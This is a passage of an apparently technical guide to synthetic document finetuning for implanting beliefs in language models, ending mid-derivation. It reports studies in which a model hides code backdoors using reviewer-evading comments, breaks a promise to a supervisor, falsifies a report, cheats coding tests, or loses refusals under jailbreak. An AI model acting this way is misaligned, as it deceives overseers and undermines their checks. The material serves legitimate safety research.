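| News item | "The chain replaced 60 ovens that could no longer hold 450°F all day" | Wear on equipment and business costs |
| Oven manual | "The Cake setting heats to 450°F. Let the door cool before cleaning it" | The design and safe use of an oven |
| Recipe | "Preheat the oven to 450°F, then grate in the frozen butter" | What a cook should do |

A model trained only on recipes might learn to write "450" after "preheat the oven to" but still estimate a bakery's maintenance budget as if its ovens ran at 350°F. The news item could help the model connect the baking temperature to the budget.

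The number of documents multiplies at each step. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, or 33,000 ideas in total. The generator wrote 1 to 10 documents per idea, so the corpus had about 180,000 documents if each number was equally likely. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Generating these 20 million tokens cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

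The universe context can describe a language model's traits instead of the outside world. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a project that started from a short list of good traits and generated Reddit threads, emails and research papers from a world where Google's Gemini has those traits.

### Wang and colleagues' tests and applications

Wang and colleagues wrote universe contexts in pairs, one for the false claim and one for the truth, and generated test questions from each pair. Two tests were multiple-choice, one on details of the false account and one asking the model to choose between the true and false versions. A third used open-ended questions. In the fourth, the model read both accounts and reasoned about which was more likely.

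Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on 40,000 documents per claim, came to believe all but the most implausible claims. Scores on the hardest test, the side-by-side comparison, fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Truth probes generally rated the false statements as truer than the real facts.

The researchers also checked whether a model learns less well from machine-written text than from real text. They collected real news articles about events after the model's training cutoff and compared them with synthetic documents about the same events. Because the real articles were about twice as long, they matched the two sets by number of tokens. The model learned the events about as well from the synthetic documents as from the real articles.

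In the hazardous-knowledge application, the false information persisted under jailbreaks, but the training may have weakened the model's refusals. An automated attack that failed on the original model succeeded on the finetuned one, which still gave only false information.

In the honeypot demonstration, the system prompt told a model to hide backdoors in code, and SDF taught it that human reviewers skip anything below an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments, which would help reviewers find the backdoors, even though it identified the claim as false when comparing it with the true account. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the demonstration doesn't show that a honeypot needs SDF.

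Wang and colleagues advise caution about using SDF outside research. Current models often express discomfort about being taught false things, and models that expect this to happen may stop trusting true statements from their developers. For a widely deployed model, the researchers suggest disclosing that it was trained with SDF, though not necessarily which claims it was taught.

### Consistency and directness

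To find out which qualities of a document matter, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders. They then had Claude revise the documents to improve different qualities. Belief rose substantially when the documents became more consistent with the universe context or stated its content more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

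A simplified calculation shows why consistency matters. Suppose a fraction f of the documents continue "preheat the oven to" with 450°F and the rest with 350°F. If the model gives 450°F a probability of p and 350°F the remainder, its average loss is

L(p) = −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

The derivative is −f/p + (1 − f)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = f. If one document in five has the wrong number, training pushes the model towards giving the intended number a probability of 80%. A vague document that mentions "the proper temperature" without the number doesn't directly train this prediction. In practice, the wording varies between documents and the model starts with a strong preference for 350°F, so although training pushes p towards f, the actual belief rate may differ.

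Results on the revision step also suggest that consistency is crucial. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly increased belief, and that the model believed some claims only when the documents had been revised. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, one round of revision improved belief, but a second left it the same or slightly lower. A developer should therefore give the generator the full universe context from the start and not rely on revision to repair the drafts.

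### Diversity and quantity

Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts that generated them. At the lowest setting, the corpus consisted of paraphrases of the universe context. Using more prompts made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning.

This explains an apparently conflicting result from Wang and colleagues. They trained one model on a million tokens of paraphrases and another on a million tokens of documents, and the two did about equally well on the side-by-side comparison. That test shows the model the claim directly, so it wouldn't detect the main advantage of diverse documents.

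That advantage probably arises because paraphrases repeat the same points in much the same setting, so a model can predict them well by learning one passage. News items, manuals and recipes put the same claim in different settings, so the model predicts them better if it connects 450°F to ovens, bakeries and butter. Slocum and colleagues favour this explanation, although they didn't measure those connections inside the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses a similar method called EntiGraph, which prompts a model to discuss how the people and things in a source text are related. The method is based on the hypothesis that good synthetic text should express knowledge in varied wording.

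Facts that don't contradict anything may need less variety. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which five rewordings of a fact were enough. The study still used 200 to 300 very short documents per subject in each language for its own invented facts, to imitate how facts appear in real text.

The document format also helps. When Slocum and colleagues matched the number of tokens, documents worked better than plain explanatory text about the claim. Synthetic chats worked as well as documents, but only when training covered both the user's and the assistant's messages.

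They tried corpora of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Beyond that, more documents mainly helped with egregious claims and the side-by-side comparison. They also tried reusing a smaller set of documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. This worked well for plausible claims, but for the egregious claim about "ignore below" comments, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 documents repeated 20 times.

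### Realism and source credibility

Documents can implant a belief even when the model can tell they are synthetic. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, yet it came to believe many of those claims after training on them. Revision made the documents look more synthetic to Claude 4 Sonnet.

The apparent authority of the sources also mattered little. Slocum and colleagues made three versions of a finished corpus, one with only real, well-known people and institutions, one with only fictional but believable ones, and one with no affiliations. Belief was about the same with all three. In the context window, by contrast, naming a government agency or newspaper as the source can change a model's answer.

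Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, especially the side-by-side comparison, where the accounts are highly technical. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the simpler vocabulary may not be what lowered belief.

### Checking the documents before training

A language model that writes thousands of documents tends to repeat itself. One safety team found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. A repeated name makes the corpus less diverse, and the trained model might also learn to associate the name with the claim being implanted. The team changed the generation prompt to include randomly generated names and a list of overused names and phrases to avoid.

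The developer can catch some problems in a small pilot by generating about five documents, reading them, correcting the universe context or the prompt, and repeating until the results are good. Five documents are too few to show how often a name recurs in a large corpus, so the full set needs its own checks. A second model can grade each document on whether it describes the claim accurately and whether it contains unwanted hints about how an AI should behave. Sutradhar and Roger filtered their documents for coherence and relevance.

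Simple code can catch repetition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) generated documents that treat a particular animal, such as the bear, as the world's most beloved. The pipeline removed documents that failed a keyword check for the belief and documents with repeated openings. It then compared the sets of five-word sequences, A and B, in each pair of documents from the same category:

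J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It dropped a document if this overlap with one already kept was at least 0.5. For example, two documents with 400 sequences each that share 300 have 500 distinct sequences between them, so their overlap is 300/500, or 0.6, and only one would stay. About 8,000 documents per animal remained.

The prompt in that study also told the generator to mention the belief only as ordinary background knowledge. This is sensible because generators often present a false claim as a surprising discovery. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one. In addition to the usual precautions, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses contamination checks to keep test material out of the training text.

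### Why a "false" label often fails

Some developers instead want a model to learn what a document contains without believing it. The obvious solution is to label the document false.

A notice that the documents were false weakened belief only in egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues also tried more conspicuous notices, calling the text a "fake document from Makebelievistan" in one version and listing exactly which parts were false in another. Neither reduced belief in the more plausible claims. A label in a synthetic chat didn't either, whether it came at the start of the user's message or the assistant's.

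The instruction to pretend blocked belief in every class of claim when it was used as a system prompt in chats. At the top of a document, it blocked belief in egregious claims but not in every other class.

The training objective helps explain why labels fail. For a label ℓ followed by a document x, the loss is

loss = −ln p(ℓ) − Σ ln p(x_t | ℓ, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Training can lower the loss by making "450" more likely after "preheat the oven to" either in general or only when the label is present. Both changes improve predictions on the labelled documents, and no other training text penalises the general change. The short label is also only about 20 tokens long, in front of a document of about 500.

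Sutradhar and Roger addressed a similar problem in prompt-conditioned SDF by adding chat examples without the tag. The labelled corpora had no such examples.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that Mayne and colleagues call this failure Negation Neglect. They found that a model can learn to respect the labels, but that this solution is unstable and further finetuning moves the model away from it. They also found the problem in behaviour, where a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

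### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's alternative, Goggles, leaves the documents unlabelled and changes the gradient, which tells the optimiser how to adjust each weight. The method works with a LoRA adapter. At each training step, a small network computes a correction r and adds it to the ordinary gradient g:

new adapter = optimiser step(old adapter, g + r)

The network computes r from the activations entering that part of the model, the gradient arriving at its output, and the adapter's current contribution. When training ends, the developer removes the network and keeps an ordinary adapter.

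The network first has to learn which corrections make a model treat a document's contents as fiction. Its training uses two loops. The inner loop finetunes an adapter on documents that make false claims, with Goggles correcting the gradients. The outer loop then asks this student model questions, without showing it the documents, and compares its answers with a teacher's. The teacher is the original model with a prompt that contains the source text and explains that it is fictional. Goggles learns by reducing

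L = KL_claim + λ KL_locality

Each KL term measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the target:

KL = Σ p_student ln(p_student / p_target)

KL_claim covers questions about the documents, where the target is the teacher's answer. KL_locality covers unrelated questions, where the student should answer like the original model. Penman set λ to 1, so both terms count equally.

The training set had about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, plus four larger collections from Mayne and colleagues. Training one Goggles module took about 190 GPU-hours. The finished module needs no teacher and works on new documents.

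Penman tested it on Qwen3-8B. One collection of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. A second described an invented dentist. Training on each lasted 656 steps and included an equal amount of ordinary text. Shorter tests of 20 steps per subject covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the model treated the content as false.

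| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "fictional" version | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "planted as a test" version | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

Penman summarises the results as about 9% correct identification with text labels and about 91% with Goggles. The four label scores average 9%, but the "fictional" version of Goggles alone averages 88%, so the 91% appears to combine both versions. The gain is very large with either figure, and the labels did no better overall than leaving the documents unlabelled.

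The "planted as a test" version teaches the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted the documents to test it. The model mentioned this origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claims, but only 10% of those that rejected the Sheeran claim. It never mentioned the origin when answering neutral questions.

In-context distillation uses the same kind of teacher during the finetuning run itself. It matched or beat the "fictional" version in both cases Penman tried, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman estimates that the 74 shorter tests would have required about 1,000 extra questions. Goggles' main advantage is therefore that a developer can reuse it.

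According to Penman, the effect also persists under further finetuning that pushes the model back towards the claim. The evidence is the 656-step runs, in which the model rejected the claims early and kept rejecting them as training continued on documents containing them as fact. But Goggles corrected the gradients from those documents throughout, so the runs don't show whether the model would still treat the claim as fiction after further training on the same documents without Goggles.

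The method has so far worked only with LoRA adapters on one 8-billion-parameter model, and each new combination of model, adapter setup and message needs its own Goggles module. Penman also warns that the correction may fail at a lower learning rate than the module was trained with, although the long runs succeeded at a tenth of that rate. Scores on two general tests, TruthfulQA and GPQA, changed by no more than measurement noise.

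The adapters trained through Goggles became unusually large. Their strongest component averaged 43, compared with 3.5 for an adapter trained on the same data without Goggles. Penman capped that component at 3.35 after each step, and the model still rejected 98% of the Sheeran claims and 78% of the dentist claims.

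## Training settings that make the agent use the belief

Even after training on well-written documents, an agent can state a belief correctly when asked but fail to use it while working. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model on documents about the coding style that an automated grader rewards. Every checkpoint correctly identified that style when asked directly. But on ten agentic coding tasks, information from the documents appeared in only about 1% of the earliest checkpoint's longest reasoning traces and about 11% of the latest checkpoint's. These figures may understate how often the belief affected the agent's work, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

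A model can also fail in the opposite way, by bringing up the belief everywhere. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false belief that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. In their examples, the model mentions the drug in advice about a career in healthcare policy and in a scene for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

Both are problems of salience, which is how readily an implanted belief comes up when nobody asks about it directly. Several training settings raise or lower salience.

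### The document tag and ordinary webtext

A model that trains only on documents about Relyvrio learns the claims in them, but it also learns that Relyvrio is a likely subject for any text. Slocum and colleagues found this second effect in a small model. They averaged the difference between the original and trained models' activations over 2,000 unrelated web pages, and the average corresponded to words connected with the implanted fact. When they pushed the trained model's activations further in that direction, it wrote text resembling its training documents.

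Their standard recipe has two countermeasures. It mixes in one ordinary web page for every synthetic document, and it puts the same short tag in front of each synthetic document. They mask the tag, so the model isn't trained to predict it. Training favors predicting Relyvrio only after the tag, because predicting it everywhere would make the model worse at predicting the web pages. The belief itself can still spread to text without the tag, probably for the same reason that it spreads beyond a "false" label, which is that almost nothing else in the training text contradicts it.

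The tag and the web pages both contribute. Using the tag without the web pages made the fact more salient. Training on the tag instead of masking it made the model believe the claim less, especially on causal-implications questions and the side-by-side comparison. Some variants that masked the first third of each document, or a summary placed in front of it, also weakened the belief. Penalising the model for departing from its original predictions on web pages worked less well than the tag. Cutting the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 made the fact much less salient but also weakened the belief.

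A smaller amount of webtext may be enough for some purposes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) kept the finetuning set at 40,000 samples and varied the amount of webtext. Mixing in one part webtext to ten parts finetuning data made the traces in the activations much harder to read. Adding more webtext helped further in two small models, although the telltale words never disappeared completely in Qwen3 1.7B.

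### Dropping both measures

These measures make a belief less likely to come up, which doesn't help a developer whose agent already ignores it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore used neither. They reasoned that the tag ties the belief to a trigger that the agent never sees during a task.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured a drawback of this kind. They used synthetic documents to give models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. Adding a masked tag weakened these habits by an average of 12.8 points on a judge's 100-point scale, but also largely removed reality drift, in which a model treats unrelated invented things as real. The experiment tested habits, so the drawback could be different for a factual belief.

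Slocum and colleagues' models did use most of their beliefs in downstream tasks, despite the tag and the webtext. The most likely explanation for the difference is the tasks. A request for smart-oven code readily prompts a model to think about baking temperatures, whereas a request to filter a list of names gives it little reason to think about graders.

Higher salience also makes an implanted belief easier to detect. Slocum and colleagues told models they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it was. Models trained on synthetic documents alone could sometimes name the implanted subject. They named it about as often when told the information was true, so they seem to have been reporting whatever was most salient. The tag and webtext together almost eliminated this ability when the model had one chance to answer, but a four-turn conversation with a second model could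 still uncover the fact. A belief this easy to uncover makes a test of whether auditors can find a hidden change artificially easy.

Højmark and colleagues worried instead that a model might recognise its belief as planted and treat the task as a test. They scanned about 80,000 responses from models trained without either measure with automated graders, then read the flagged cases. They found one response in which a model wondered whether the grader's preference was a "red herring". The scan could catch only doubts that a model wrote down, and the team didn't check how many the graders missed. The result is still reasonable evidence that dropping the measures did little harm on these tasks. For an auditing exercise, the tag and webtext remain the better choice.

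### Token budgets, epochs and optimiser settings

Apollo's researchers have also used fewer and longer documents than Slocum and colleagues.

| Setting | Slocum and colleagues | Apollo's usual run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b |
| Synthetic documents | 40,000 | About 9,600 |
| Average length | About 500 tokens | About 2,100 tokens |
| Web pages | 40,000 | None in some experiments |
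| Adapter rank | 64 | 32 |
| Documents per update (batch size) | 8 | 8 |

The synthetic text comes to almost the same amount:

40,000 × 500 = 20.0 million tokens

9,600 × 2,100 = 20.2 million tokens

Despite these similar totals, the two training setups differ. With eight documents per update, one pass through the synthetic text takes 5,000 updates in the first case and 1,200 in Apollo's, so each of Apollo's updates averages over about four times as much text. Many short documents may also cover more varied settings than fewer long ones, and Apollo's researchers acknowledge that shorter documents might have improved diversity.

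An epoch is one pass through the training set. Apollo compared 1, 3, 5 and 7 epochs while holding the total at about 20.5 million tokens, so more epochs meant fewer different documents. Three epochs, with roughly 3,200 documents used three times each, gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour in several experiments. Using three epochs instead of one would cut the cost of generating documents by two-thirds, but this is risky for claims that contradict basic knowledge, since Slocum and colleagues found that heavy repetition weakened belief in one such claim. Højmark and colleagues themselves chose a single epoch for the reward-seeking study after early experiments on the two gpt-oss models.

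Their learning rate rose from zero to a peak of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 300 updates, a quarter of a 1,200-update run, and then fell along a cosine curve. They tried different learning rates and numbers of epochs but kept the rank, batch size and schedule from earlier runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and rank 64 for one epoch on Qwen3.5-27B. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents and one epoch for their single-fact comparison models. These settings worked on particular models with particular corpora, and none of the teams shows that its own would suit another model, so they are starting points for a pilot run.

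Adapter rank and training time can partly substitute for each other. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 one after one epoch over 40,000 documents, but implanted strong beliefs after ten epochs.

Apollo also tried to get more effect from less training by exaggerating the change when the model generates text:

z = z_trained + α(z_trained − z_original)

Here z is the list of scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and α sets the amount of exaggeration. This strengthened the effect, but its advantage over slightly longer training was too small to justify running two models at once.

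#### Gibberish

Training on documents can damage a model's ability to end its reply. The answer starts normally, then runs on into random tokens or text that looks like a web page. Apollo saw this in 2% to 10% of responses from gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The researchers suspected that the models were unlearning the token that ends a turn, because the documents have no chat formatting. Adding that token to the end of each document didn't solve the problem.

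A high gibberish rate can also distort a measurement if one version of a model produces gibberish more often than another. Højmark and colleagues discarded the gibberish responses, then repeated their main o3 analysis with them included and found the same trend.

### Matching the documents to the task

If an agent recalls a belief only when asked, the training documents may describe the belief in contexts too unlike the agent's tasks. Suppose the belief is that European regulators prefer defensive programming, in which code catches errors and carries on, and the task is to refactor a server written in TypeScript. The agent may not recall a document about regulators in general, but one about the error handling they require in TypeScript services matches the task much more closely. Apollo saw large improvements in recall from rewriting the universe this way, though the researchers think the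 problem may mostly affect smaller models, which generalise less well.

A method that takes less work is to leave the documents as they are and put the task's actual prompt in front of each one. This teaches the model to expect the belief's subject after that prompt, and it improved recall more than anything else Apollo tried. It also teaches the model to follow a task prompt with a document instead of an answer, which is probably why some models began to write like pretraining text and became much worse assistants. Apollo largely stopped using the method.

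Matching the documents more closely to the test also makes a good result weaker evidence that the agent would use the belief elsewhere. A developer who needs the belief in one known task can accept this, but a researcher studying how the agent generalises should test it on some tasks unlike the documents.

If the belief is about how the model itself should behave, developers can also train it on example conversations after the documents. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, chat training after the documents gave Gemini 3 Flash the intended traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training examples. Højmark and colleagues couldn't use such examples, because they wanted to see what a model would do with a belief without being shown how to respond.

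### Opposite beliefs about a grader

Their study measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Graders usually reward the behaviour the developer intends, so a reward-seeking model is hard to tell from one that wants to do what its developer intends. The researchers therefore changed the model's belief about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed to match.

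In early trials they implanted one preference at a time, and this failed. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a fictional EU law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It concluded that the leadership must want them too. The solution was to implant two conflicting preferences together. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of responses that use comprehensions, the gap is

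gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions) − R(grader prefers loops)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team wrote 24 universe contexts, covering three pairs of coding styles and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Each context yielded 4,600 documents totaling about 10.2 million tokens, and these totals differed by fewer than 500 tokens across contexts. Training a model on two opposing sets therefore used 9,200 documents and took 1,150 updates. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI following the preference, because the model could simply imitate that behavior. Finetuning used LoRA adapters for the open-weight models and updated all the weights of OpenAI's o3 checkpoints.

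#### Checking that the beliefs took

After training, the researchers asked each model which authority preferred which style. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b answered correctly at least 78% of the time for every pairing, and at least 93% of the time when asked about the grader. The version trained to please OpenAI's leadership did worst, recalling EU law's preference only 27% of the time when the leadership preferred the opposite. When the researchers retrained it on the EU documents alone, recall rose to 100%, so those documents were good enough to teach the belief.

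Højmark and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's tendency to give the answer its chosen authority would prefer. In 18% of the answers examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's. In 33%, it swapped the two, so confusion between the paired beliefs is probably part of the explanation too.

They also retrained one pairing five times on gpt-oss-20b, each time with a different sample of documents. The share of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. Any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, and these runs used an earlier recipe with the tag and webtext, so fully independent runs could vary more.

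#### What the models did

One version of the experiment tests honesty. The agent can finish a coding task only with a restricted tool, and to gain access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other taught the reverse. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise at an early and a late checkpoint of an o3 training run that had no safety training.

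| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on either set of documents. Believing that the grader rewards task completion therefore barely changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more salient, whichever behavior the grader was said to reward. Comparing one trained copy with the original model would have mixed this side effect with the effect of the belief, but two copies trained on opposite beliefs should largely share the side effect.

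This task closely resembles situations in the documents. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the agent had to decide whether to falsify a regulatory report.

For coding style, the researchers report differences in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the rates in the two copies. On this scale, the gaps in the honesty table would be about 0.7 and 4.2. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late o3 checkpoints. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The team also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version.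 For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Salience is the most serious alternative explanation for the trend in o3. The late checkpoint brought up the implanted beliefs more often, so it might have responded more strongly even if it gave the grader no more weight. To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the responses whose reasoning recalled an implanted preference correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pairing with the grader. This evidence is helpful but limited, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten added tasks, and none on several.

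Finding no gap would be even harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. If an unfamiliar model's behaviour didn't change, it could mean that the model has no tendency to pursue what the grader rewards, or that the training didn't make the belief salient enough to affect its work.

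## Damage to other beliefs, preferences and abilities

A model that comes to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should also change some related beliefs, such as by expecting bakeries to use more energy. It should not become less sure that penicillin exists, less consistent in its preferences or worse at arithmetic. Weight edits cause unwanted changes like these, and training on documents changes much more of the model than they do.

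### Beliefs close to the implanted one

One researcher used SDF to implant three false claims in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, one claim per model, and measured the wanted and unwanted changes. Each claim came with 20 statements that it makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated controls. For example, the claim that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024 makes it more likely that schools would update their science curricula in 2025, but has no bearing on whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. Before and after training, a truth probe gave each statement a probability of being true.

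| False claim | Model | The claim | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need 450°F and frozen butter | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Astronomers found a dwarf planet in 2024 | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| The results of sums depend on location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
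| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 3B model, average scores rose for the consequences of all three claims, but scores for some of the unrelated controls also changed. The controls were more stable in the 8B model, where scores clearly rose for the consequences of only one claim. Each average covers just 20 statements, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

Statements the model was already confident about, with starting probabilities near 0 or 1, moved more than those near 0.5. The rank correlation between starting probability and change was −0.67 for consequences and −0.39 for negations. Confident beliefs may be easier to change, but the same pattern could also appear if the probe had become less certain about everything, which would pull extreme readings towards the middle. In the 8B model, the average reading for plainly true statements did fall from 0.90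 to between 0.70 and 0.83. However, the unrelated controls showed no such trend, which counts against this explanation.

A change of subject matter can narrow the gap between the probe's readings for plainly true and plainly false statements about as much as false content does, so the falsity of the documents may not be the cause. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims, and to 0.75 after training on mathematical reasoning. After training on two sets of ordinary dialogue, it was 0.88 and 0.89.

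### How far a belief spreads

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compared two ways of changing a model's views. The first was training on conversations that stated liberal or conservative beliefs. This shifted the models' answers most on direct political questions and less on questions more distant in meaning, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. The second was SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and it didn't change their behaviour in downstream tasks.

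The study concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. The comparison is suggestive, but the two methods used different subjects and tasks. Slocum and colleagues' models acted on many of their implanted facts, so the effects of SDF can extend beyond answers to the questions closest to the documents.

It can also be hard to predict which way finetuning will shift a model's beliefs on distant topics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. The shared shift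 looks more like a side effect of finetuning than a generalization from the team preferences.

The effects of political training can also spread between topics because the model handles different topics with some of the same components. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish general political neurons, which influence the model's stance on several topics, from neurons specific to one topic. Changing the general neurons would affect the model's stance on topics that the training data never mentioned.

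### Reality drift

Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and products, and the trained model should believe in those. With reality drift, it also begins to believe in invented things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues measured this with about 150 names of three kinds: real (penicillin), fictional (the Millennium Falcon) and made up for the test (Orrenhaus Labs). They gave the model a question such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

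b = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The researchers adjusted these probabilities for the length of each ending and averaged b over seven phrasings and several system prompts. Two further quantities follow:

separation = average b for real things − average b for made-up things

reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

Before training, Qwen3-14B gave real things an average of 92.9% and made-up things 5.5%, a separation of 87.4 points. Training on synthetic documents describing a hidden habit reduced this separation. Averaged over four such habits, it fell to 31.4 points with ordinary SDF, which trains the post-trained model directly, and to 69.7 points with grafting, which learns the weight change on the pretrained model and then adds it to the post-trained one.

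| Training | Separation | Reality drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 0 |
| Ordinary SDF | 31.4 | 87.4 − 31.4 = 56.0 |
| Grafting | 69.7 | 87.4 − 69.7 = 17.7 |

Drift was 68% lower with grafting (17.7 rather than 56.0). Most of the drift came from the model's greater belief in made-up things. Its average belief in them was 58.8% after ordinary SDF. The model also found famous fiction more credible. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55% after ordinary SDF and to 25% after grafting.

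Separation measured by truth probes also fell, from 30.0 points to 9.7 with ordinary SDF and 18.6 with grafting. Here, though, the main change was that real things scored as less real.

Drift in a forced choice between two words may not appear in ordinary answers, so the two-word test is sensitive to damage but a poor estimate of how often a user would see it. In a separate experiment on Olmo 3 32B, ordinary SDF raised the average for famous fictional things from 4.7% to 39.8% on this test. When the model wrote its own answers and a judge graded them, it treated fictional things as real only 2% of the time, the same as before training.

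### Preference coherence

Training can also make a model's preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, then fitted a statistical model that gives every item a utility with some random variation. From this they calculated P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model prefers x to y, and averaged over pairs:

decisiveness = average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

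On the scale used here, a model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always makes the same choice between two items scores 100. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after ordinary SDF. If every pair were equally decisive, this would be a change from an 83–17 split to a 67–33 split. A developer may want to change what a model prefers, but this drop means that the model's preferences became less definite.

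Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports the same loss in almost every model organism tested. These included models trained to play characters and models with emergent misalignment, so the problem isn't specific to training on synthetic documents. Many still did well on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but followed instructions less reliably. One model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

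Some of this evidence has other possible explanations. The model with broken reasoning came from the AuditBench collection, and one of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained it in a chat format without reasoning tags. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The drop in decisiveness is harder to dismiss, and the second commenter accepted that it may reflect a real effect.

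### Why adding the update approximates midtraining

The most faithful way to give a model a belief from early training is to midtrain the pretrained model on the documents and then repeat all of its post-training. Grafting avoids that second step. Let θ_base be the pretrained weights and θ_post the normal post-trained weights. Training the pretrained model on the documents gives

Δ_SDF = θ_base+SDF − θ_base

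Post-training that model would add some further change, U:

θ_midtrained = θ_base + Δ_SDF + U

Nobody knows U without running the post-training. Grafting assumes that it would be the same as the change post-training made to the original model, θ_post − θ_base. Substituting this gives

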